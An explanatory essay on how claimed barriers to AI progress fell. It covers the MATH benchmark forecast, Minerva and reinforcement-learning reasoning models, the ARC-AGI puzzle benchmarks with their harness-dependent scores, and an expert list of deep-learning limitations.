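Researchers overcame the Winograd Schema Challenge with a scalable method that nobody was using in 2012. They trained large neural networks on billions of words of ordinary text, then compared the probabilities the networks assigned to different sentences. Once researchers had that method, most of the improvement came from larger models. The models that correctly answered the questions GPT-3 got wrong were usually larger and had extra training on following instructions, so those gains came from scale combined with other changes.

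Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern were wrong about the most likely route to passing the test. Whether they were also wrong about what a passing system must have depends on how one describes a model that answers a question about what fits in a suitcase correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Current models have much of what we call common sense if the term means getting most everyday questions right. A stricter definition would require never making the kind of mistake that no adult would make, and a test with two possible answers per question and a pass mark near 90% could not have detected that.

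## Competition mathematics and the MATH benchmark

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested language models on 5,000 problems from school competitions. The answer to a problem could be any number or formula, so guessing hardly ever worked. The models answered between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems correctly. The researchers calculated that, if the trend with model size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would probably require "new algorithmic advancements". The next year, a Google model with 540 billion parameters reached 50% on the same benchmark.

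### The 2021 extrapolation

The MATH collection has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a written solution. In one problem, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because he can choose one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours. A program grades only the final answer, by comparing it with the key.

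For comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who didn't like mathematics got eight right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%).

The trend came from four versions of GPT-2. The team trained them first on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then on the MATH training problems.

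| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.7 | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% |

Hendrycks and his co-authors assumed that every tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of percentage points. The smallest and largest models are enough to reproduce their figure:

- The largest model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is 1.18 tenfold increases, and it scored 1.5 points higher. That makes 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
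- Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases.
- 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters multiplied by 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast extends across 26 tenfold increases in parameters from data that cover little more than one. With 5,000 test problems, chance could move each score by about two thirds of a percentage point in either direction, so the same data are compatible with anything from roughly 16 to 70 further tenfold increases. The paper also tested GPT-3, which saw only eight solved examples in its prompt and scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. The same calculation from those scores gives about 10²⁹ parameters, a million times fewer than the forecast.

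There was also little reason to expect the percentage of problems solved to rise in a straight line, since it can stay near zero for a long time while the loss falls steadily.

Two other experiments in the paper turned out to matter more than the trend. In one, the smallest GPT-2, trained on additional exercises, did about as well as a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had not been trained on them, although the GPT-3 model had about 130 times as many parameters.

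In the other experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues asked the largest GPT-2 to write out a full solution before answering, and its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake derailed the text that followed, and they expected written steps to help once models became more reliable. Even when a model with 0.7 billion parameters received the entire human solution except the final answer, it got only about 40% right.

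### Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built the Google model, Minerva, from an existing language model called PaLM, as they describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They continued PaLM's training on web pages and scientific papers that contain mathematics, and took care to keep the formulas intact. The task was still to predict the next token. They then showed the model four solved problems with their working, so that it would write a chain of thought for each new problem.

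They also tried voting. The model attempted each problem many times, with some randomness, and the program kept the most common final answer. The smaller models made 256 attempts per problem and the largest made 64.

| Parameters (billions) | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

This table separates most of the contributions. The largest PaLM has 63 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 7 points higher. Training on technical text added 25 points to the largest model's score, and even the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. The largest model's extra training took about 3% as much compute as PaLM's original training, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

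But size mattered much more after training on technical text. Minerva gained about 11 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 4 for PaLM and 1.28 for the GPT-2 models of 2021. The Minerva figure probably understates the effect of size, because the largest model trained on 26 billion technical tokens and the smallest on 164 billion.

Voting added another 11 to 17 points. It works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If the model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right one will nearly always win. Picking the solution the model gave the highest probability worked much less well. With the 62-billion-parameter model and a slightly stricter answer check, that method scored 23.8%, compared with 42.0% for voting.

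The Minerva results include no comparison with and without written steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested later models in *To CoT or not to CoT?* and found that chain of thought raised MATH scores by as much as 41.6 points. It helped mainly with carrying out calculations. On the MMLU exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from those with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

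Written steps lowered the score in 2021 and later raised it enormously, and model size seems to be the main reason. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Google's tests on mathematical word problems, chain of thought beat direct answers only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. GPT-2 was trained with far fewer. The 2021 measurement was right for a model of its size, but a model that small could not have shown how useful the technique would become.

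Minerva might also have memorised the answers, since some MATH problems are on the web. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training pages for 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model was right and most consistent, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and the model did about as well as before. A more serious weakness is that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. The team checked a sample by hand and estimated that this happened in 8% of correct answers overall and 30% at the hardest level.

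### Why accuracy can jump while skill grows smoothly

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The model then solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Each step right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If every MATH problem took ten steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 60% to 70% would barely change its share of correct final answers, while raising it from 80% to 95% would turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. On the same assumption, the best score of 2021 would correspond to 77% accuracy per step, and Minerva's 33.6% to 90%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real problems vary in length and a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. But they show how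 a model can do most of the individual steps correctly and still score very low on the test.

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about what Wei and colleagues called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic tasks including three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply.

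One of their examples, Word in Context, is itself a small claimed barrier. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

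Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability of about p^L, which rises abruptly even when p rises smoothly. When they counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's four-digit additions instead of the wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they asked many more questions, they found that the small models' accuracy was above zero but too low for a short test to detect. They also created a jump on purpose by giving an image classifier credit only when it got several pictures in a row right.

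Wei and his co-authors had considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer's group replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A small rise in the model's probability for the right option changes the score on a question from zero to one if it moves that option ahead of the most likely wrong option.

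Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a measure with no such threshold, and still found improvement only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models with the same size and data can show a jump or a gradual rise depending on the random numbers used in training. On that account, a model tends either to learn a skill or to miss it, and the chance of learning it grows smoothly with size.

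The closest parallel to MATH is in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), which tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Final scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. But a simple formula fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step. Its predictions failed only on the last step, an easy division, most likely because earlier errors had accumulated.

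Compounding errors therefore seem to be the best explanation for the jump in final-answer accuracy in mathematics. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a right answer, but a score near zero gives little information about how far a model is from success. This is the main reason the extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters failed so badly.

### Learning from checked answers

Minerva learned mathematics by predicting text that people had written. The next large gains came from reasoning models, which also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the training goes like this:

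1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the text of the better solutions more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

To decide what counts as better, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared attempts at the same problem with each other:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

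A has the same role here as in the Dota 2 program. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so A is 0 for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Models had reached that point by 2022. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with voting, but at least one of its 256 attempts had the right answer for 84.5% of the problems. Lewkowycz's team estimated that this second figure would still be above 68% if right answers reached through faulty reasoning were excluded. The model often produced a right solution that voting did not select. A reward for right answers identifies the successful attempts during training.

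DeepSeek tested this almost in isolation on R1-Zero, a model that had no worked solutions to copy in this stage of training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the results on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition that supplied some of the most difficult MATH problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 15.6% to 71.0%, and voting raised it to 86.7%. The finished model, R1, which also learned from some worked examples, scored 79.8%. None of this required more parameters, but reinforcement learning takes compute, and the trained model uses much more compute per answer.

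Reasoning models also seem to have dealt with the snowball effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common words with a number for each, and in every round the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. A model with 32 billion parameters was almost perfect in the first round but usually made a mistake within 15 rounds.

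The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier rounds. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made, as Hendrycks's group had suspected in 2021. Larger models could go on for longer but were just as prone to this effect. Reasoning models did not show it. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single round, while R1, which DeepSeek built from it, did over 100 and GPT-5 did over 2,100.

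A small improvement per step has a large effect on tasks this long. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly.

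### From MATH to research problems

By January 2025 the best reasoning models scored about 95% on MATH. Developers usually measured this on a sample of 500 problems. All the problems in MATH and their solutions had been public for almost four years, so the models may have memorized some of the answers, as with the Winograd schemas.

New competitions avoid this problem. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad also requires complete proofs, which human experts mark, so a lucky final answer earns very little. It is a far better test at this level than MATH, on which the gold medallist in the 2021 comparison had already scored 90%.

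FrontierMath, a collection of problems by the research organisation Epoch AI, goes beyond school competitions. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

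The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But faulty problems can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of the full set would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

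### The verdict

The prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors is more defensible than their figure of 10³⁵ parameters suggests. They predicted what would happen if people only made the existing models bigger, and PaLM came close to testing that. Their trend implies a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The match is partly luck, since PaLM hadn't trained on their exercises or on the MATH problems. But even at the faster rate at which PaLM improved between its two largest versions, reaching 40% would have taken about 10¹⁸ parameters. Scale alone was therefore not enough, if the test is whether the old method would have worked at an affordable size.

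On the other hand, the 2021 paper had said that large strides would need conceptual breakthroughs, and Minerva passed the paper's 40% mark without anything most researchers would call one. Minerva was a transformer that predicted the next token, and its developers described a better collection of training text as their main novelty. The 2021 paper had already shown that training on mathematical text helped a great deal. It had also tried written solutions, but its models were too small to benefit from them. Voting was new, but it is hardly an algorithm in the sense that the paper seems to use the word.

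Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, but "new algorithmic advancements" is a fair description of it. Changing only the training objective, from predicting text to getting right answers, raised the same model's score on a hard competition from 15.6% to 71.0% and fixed a weakness that larger models still had. The argument for crediting scale is that rewarding successful attempts is a decades-old idea, which worked on mathematics only because pretraining had produced models that sometimes succeeded. On that view, this case resembles Dota 2, where an old algorithm needed more compute.

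Whether scale overcame the barrier therefore depends on which score counts as success. Scale with adjustments took models past 40%, the level that the 2021 paper had called impractical. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning, a new method that scales, took them most of the way from there to Olympiad gold. The 2021 paper correctly predicted that larger versions of the same models would not solve MATH, but it underestimated how much of the remedy was already available.

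Nearly all these results come from problems with known answers, which allow a program to grade tests and assign rewards during training. MATH can't measure how well the same method works when nobody knows the answer, or when the hard part is deciding which question to ask.

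## Abstract puzzles and the ARC benchmarks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought most AI test scores were misleading because models could practise for the tests, for example by training on thousands of competition problems. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles that he hoped nobody could practise for. For five years language models solved almost none of them. In December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 solved most of them, and people still disagree about whether scale was the reason.

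### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He imagined a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, it could play any given video game well but would be useless at anything else. His real example was OpenAI Five, which had practiced extensively but which ordinary players learned to beat within days of its public release.

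Skill at a task is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn other things too. A chess program may have got its skill in a way that doesn't help with anything else.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

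intelligence = skill reached × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more a task differs from what the system has seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. Chollet expressed these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

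### The puzzles

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. A one-row version, with 2 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for an empty cell, would turn 2 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 2 1. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though the original rules allowed three attempts.

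Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the shape that appears most often. None needs language or school knowledge. They rely on ideas that some psychologists think people are born with, for example that objects don't vanish and that one thing can be inside or outside another. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

There were good reasons to expect larger language models to fail. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Three examples are also far too few to train a network in the usual way. Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 were much like his imaginary storage program, and that training them on more data would not help them with anything unlike it. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach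 ARC, though he said methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise better.

He recommended program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output. Someone would first have to write the building blocks, such as "move until contact" or "count the shapes".

### From GPT-3 to o3

Program synthesis did better than language models at first. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written building blocks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which runs the tests and offers prizes for solving them. GPT-3, which had come close to human scores on the Winograd schemas, scored 0% on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High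 Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024).

The o3 announcement gave two results, both on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept from the public:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are rough because OpenAI later released a different version of o3 and never set a price for this one. ARC Prize has revised its estimates more than once and now uses the price of a later model, o3-pro. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) recorded in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the lower setting had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

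OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allowed that, and the test puzzles were different, but the training could still have taught the model what kinds of puzzle rules to expect. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

### Was o3 scaling?

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's announcement, saw o3 as a new kind of system. He thought an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves whichever fits the prompt, but can't combine them into a new program for a new problem. He suggested that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which acts as a program in plain language. On this account, scaling up the models of 2019 to 2023 would never have been enough: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

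The opposing view is that o3 was still a language model, and that OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning and test-time compute instead of pretraining. ARC Prize's own 2026 paper calls test-time compute a "second scaling paradigm". The two o3 results isolate part of the effect of this scaling, because the model was the same and only the number of attempts changed. About 170 times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 24.3% to 12.5%, or around five percentage points for each tenfold increase.

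But with six attempts, o3 was already 70 points ahead of GPT-4o. By ARC Prize's published token counts, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, roughly the length of a short novel. So most of the improvement came from whatever had taught the model to use that much reasoning well, and much less came from the extra attempts.

Some evidence also counts against Chollet's remark about GPT-4. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He reported solving 50% of the public test puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when it simply answered. The improvement took a great deal of computation, as well as the idea of using a separate program to run the candidates and discard the wrong ones.

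Chollet said he was guessing at how o3 worked. He supposed that a second model guided its search and that it depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later showed that a model can learn to reason at length without either, from rewards for right answers, though this doesn't establish how OpenAI built o3.

His claim about pretraining was better supported. ARC Prize reported in 2026 that the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without extended reasoning. Both sides can accept that result, but they disagree about whether reinforcement learning on written reasoning counts as a new idea or as an old one with more compute. The same difficulty came up with the MATH benchmark.

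### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but harder rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the new puzzles combine several rules and use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, which ARC Prize verified.

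Some of that skill may come from practice on very similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until it has practised on millions of puzzles much like the private ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

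That is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence of deliberate practice, because the puzzles have been on a public website since 2019 and people have often written about them. Practice on invented puzzles clearly works, though. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team relied on synthetic puzzles and on test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters to each new puzzle before it answers. Chollet had written in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, and ARC-AGI-2 did not meet that standard.

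High scores may also overstate what a model has learned about each rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid can also apply the same rule in closely related tasks, as someone who had learned it could. Kocijan and colleagues raised much the same question about the Winograd schemas.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then carry out a plan. Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that the games would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal.

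The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the player's number, with a cap for players who beat the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total.

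As with MATH, scores near zero are hard to interpret. A model that finished the first level of every game using three times as many actions as a human, and then got stuck, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

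OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a different harness, it scored 99.9% on the same games that same day.

### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software around a model. In a game, it gives the model the current screen, passes the model's action to the game and sets how much of the game's history the model receives on the next turn. The amount of history matters a great deal because a language model has no other memory of the game.

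ARC Prize's standard harness was deliberately simple. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

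ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. The "provider adapter" in this table uses OpenAI's own method of managing the history:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the adapter should have little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from a better record of the game.

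Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models, because all models are tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions, so Astra's score was about eight times as high. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW admits it did, and so credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging whether a system available in 2026 can learn unfamiliar games.

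ARC Prize had a reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind such a result comes from the harness's designers. The provider adapter is different, because OpenAI built these features for general use. Human players also remember their recent thoughts, so withholding a model's earlier reasoning makes its test less like theirs. Part of the failure in early 2026 was therefore probably due to models losing access to their earlier reasoning during the test.

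The adapter results also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that models would need many more actions than people even after they learned to win. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were and what each control did. These notes look rather like the short programs Chollet had wanted, although nobody had supplied the building blocks by hand.

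But the action count covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures experience within the game and leaves out what the model practised during training. People also start with years of experience, but OpenAI hasn't said how many puzzle games Astra had played before. So Astra has matched people at learning these games once it starts playing, which is a weaker result than matching their learning efficiency as Chollet defined it. Its best run was also expensive, at $18,817, or roughly $340 per game if that covers the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

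At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) was still giving the same two figures. Newer models can hardly improve on the higher one.

### What outsiders can attribute to scale

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of o3, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That description could fit almost any mix of scale and new ideas.

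Comparisons within a single model are more informative because they hold the training fixed. Extra attempts added 12 points to o3's score. Astra's score changed by up to 45 points with reasoning effort on the standard harness, and by 36 to 81 points with the choice of harness, depending on the effort. But more effort doesn't always help. Astra did better with no reasoning than with a low amount, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as models think for longer.

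Comparisons between models are much less informative. The rise from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026 may have come from more compute, better training methods, millions of practice puzzles or all of these. Cost per puzzle is a poor substitute for the missing information. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

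### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize has responded to each success with a harder test and a statement that the winning system isn't artificial general intelligence (AGI). To its critics, this looks like an old habit. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need intelligence, many people replied that it wasn't thinking.

Chollet answered this charge in 2019, before anyone had come close to solving his puzzles. He argued that no particular skill can prove intelligence in a machine, because developers can aim for that skill directly. ARC Prize also started work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, long before o3, and announced what ARC-AGI-3 would test before releasing it. ARC-AGI-2 added longer chains of rules, and ARC-AGI-3 added exploration and unstated goals. The old scores still stand, and ARC Prize called both o3 and Astra major advances, which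 counts against the accusation that it refuses to accept results.

The critics still have a point about how people interpreted the tests. The 2019 paper claimed that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", a much stronger claim than the later description of it as a research tool. If success on a version of ARC doesn't show general intelligence, failure on it can't show that general intelligence is missing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026, though OpenAI said the model had already solved open problems in mathematics.

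ARC Prize also defines its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, so the target moves as AI improves. In 2024 Chollet proposed a firmer standard, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Designers can still devise such tasks, but their tests don't last as long. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months.

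### The verdict

Models overcame ARC-AGI-1 by learning to reason at length before answering, a new method that scales with test-time compute. Chollet was right that larger versions of GPT-3 would not solve the benchmark, and five years of near-zero scores are unusually good evidence for that. He overestimated how much knowledge people would have to build in. He had argued that general AI systems should start with hard-coded knowledge of objects, numbers and space, but language models apparently learned enough of this from data.

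Models of the same general kind beat the two later versions, with no announced change as large as the step from GPT-4o to o3. That would fit scale with adjustments, but the evidence is not conclusive. The adjustments may have included heavy practice on similar puzzles, and better memory clearly contributed a great deal on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, where a system may have to decide for itself what is worth doing.

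## Barriers that remain, and lists of barriers written in advance

The six barriers described so far all fell, at least in part, which makes them good case studies of how a barrier can fall. They cannot show how often barriers fall, because these six histories would read the same whether researchers had claimed ten barriers since 1960 or ten thousand.

Finding out how often claimed barriers fall requires a list written before the outcomes were known and a check of every item on it, including the forgotten ones. A few such lists exist from 2018 to 2022. Many of their items are too vague to check, but nobody picked the items knowing which would fall.

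### Forty limitations from 25 experts

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in machine learning, neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and mathematics in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI published GPT-3. She asked what kept deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, from producing a system that could match an average adult on the mental skills needed for paid work. Their answers yielded 40 limitations. Cremer chose the experts for their varied views, so the list shows which objections existed but not how common each one was among experts.

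The optimists thought that existing techniques, some good ideas and far more compute might be enough, and that reasoning or planning might appear once networks were large enough. The pessimists thought the field lacked basic insights and that networks would need disproportionately more data for each new ability. Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts?
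- Is their success on new examples a reason to expect human-like generalisation?
- Does intelligence need compact causal models of the world, and can deep learning build them?
- Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Does a system have to learn by acting in a real environment?

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, restated 34 of the limitations as abilities that networks would have to acquire. This is how eight of them stand:

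| Ability | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Met | Fluent translation and correct analysis of sentences |
| Mathematical reasoning | Met | Olympiad proofs at gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Answering open questions about images | Partly met | Good descriptions, but serious counting errors |
| Object permanence | Partly met | Generated worlds that stay consistent for about a minute |
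| Learning from little data | Partly met | New puzzles learned from three examples, after enormous training |
| Coping without clear rewards or quick feedback | Partly met | Success on ARC-AGI-3 but not on NetHack |
| Continual learning | Unmet | Parameters that normally stay fixed after release |
| Conscious perception | Too vague | No agreed test |

Grammar in this list means both constructing sentences and analyzing them. Translation is good evidence that models can construct sentences. On analysis, Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 was far better than earlier models at drawing tree diagrams of complicated sentences.

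Models answer most ordinary questions about pictures well, but they sometimes describe what is usually there rather than what the picture shows. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, for example adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models counting questions about them. The models answered correctly about 17% of the time.

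Object permanence means keeping track of things that are out of sight. In August 2025 Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates video worlds that a user can explore, could retain what was off screen for about a minute. IntPhys 2, a test that Meta published the same year, requires telling possible scenes from impossible ones, such as one where an object ceases to exist while hidden. People found this easy, but most video models did no better than chance.

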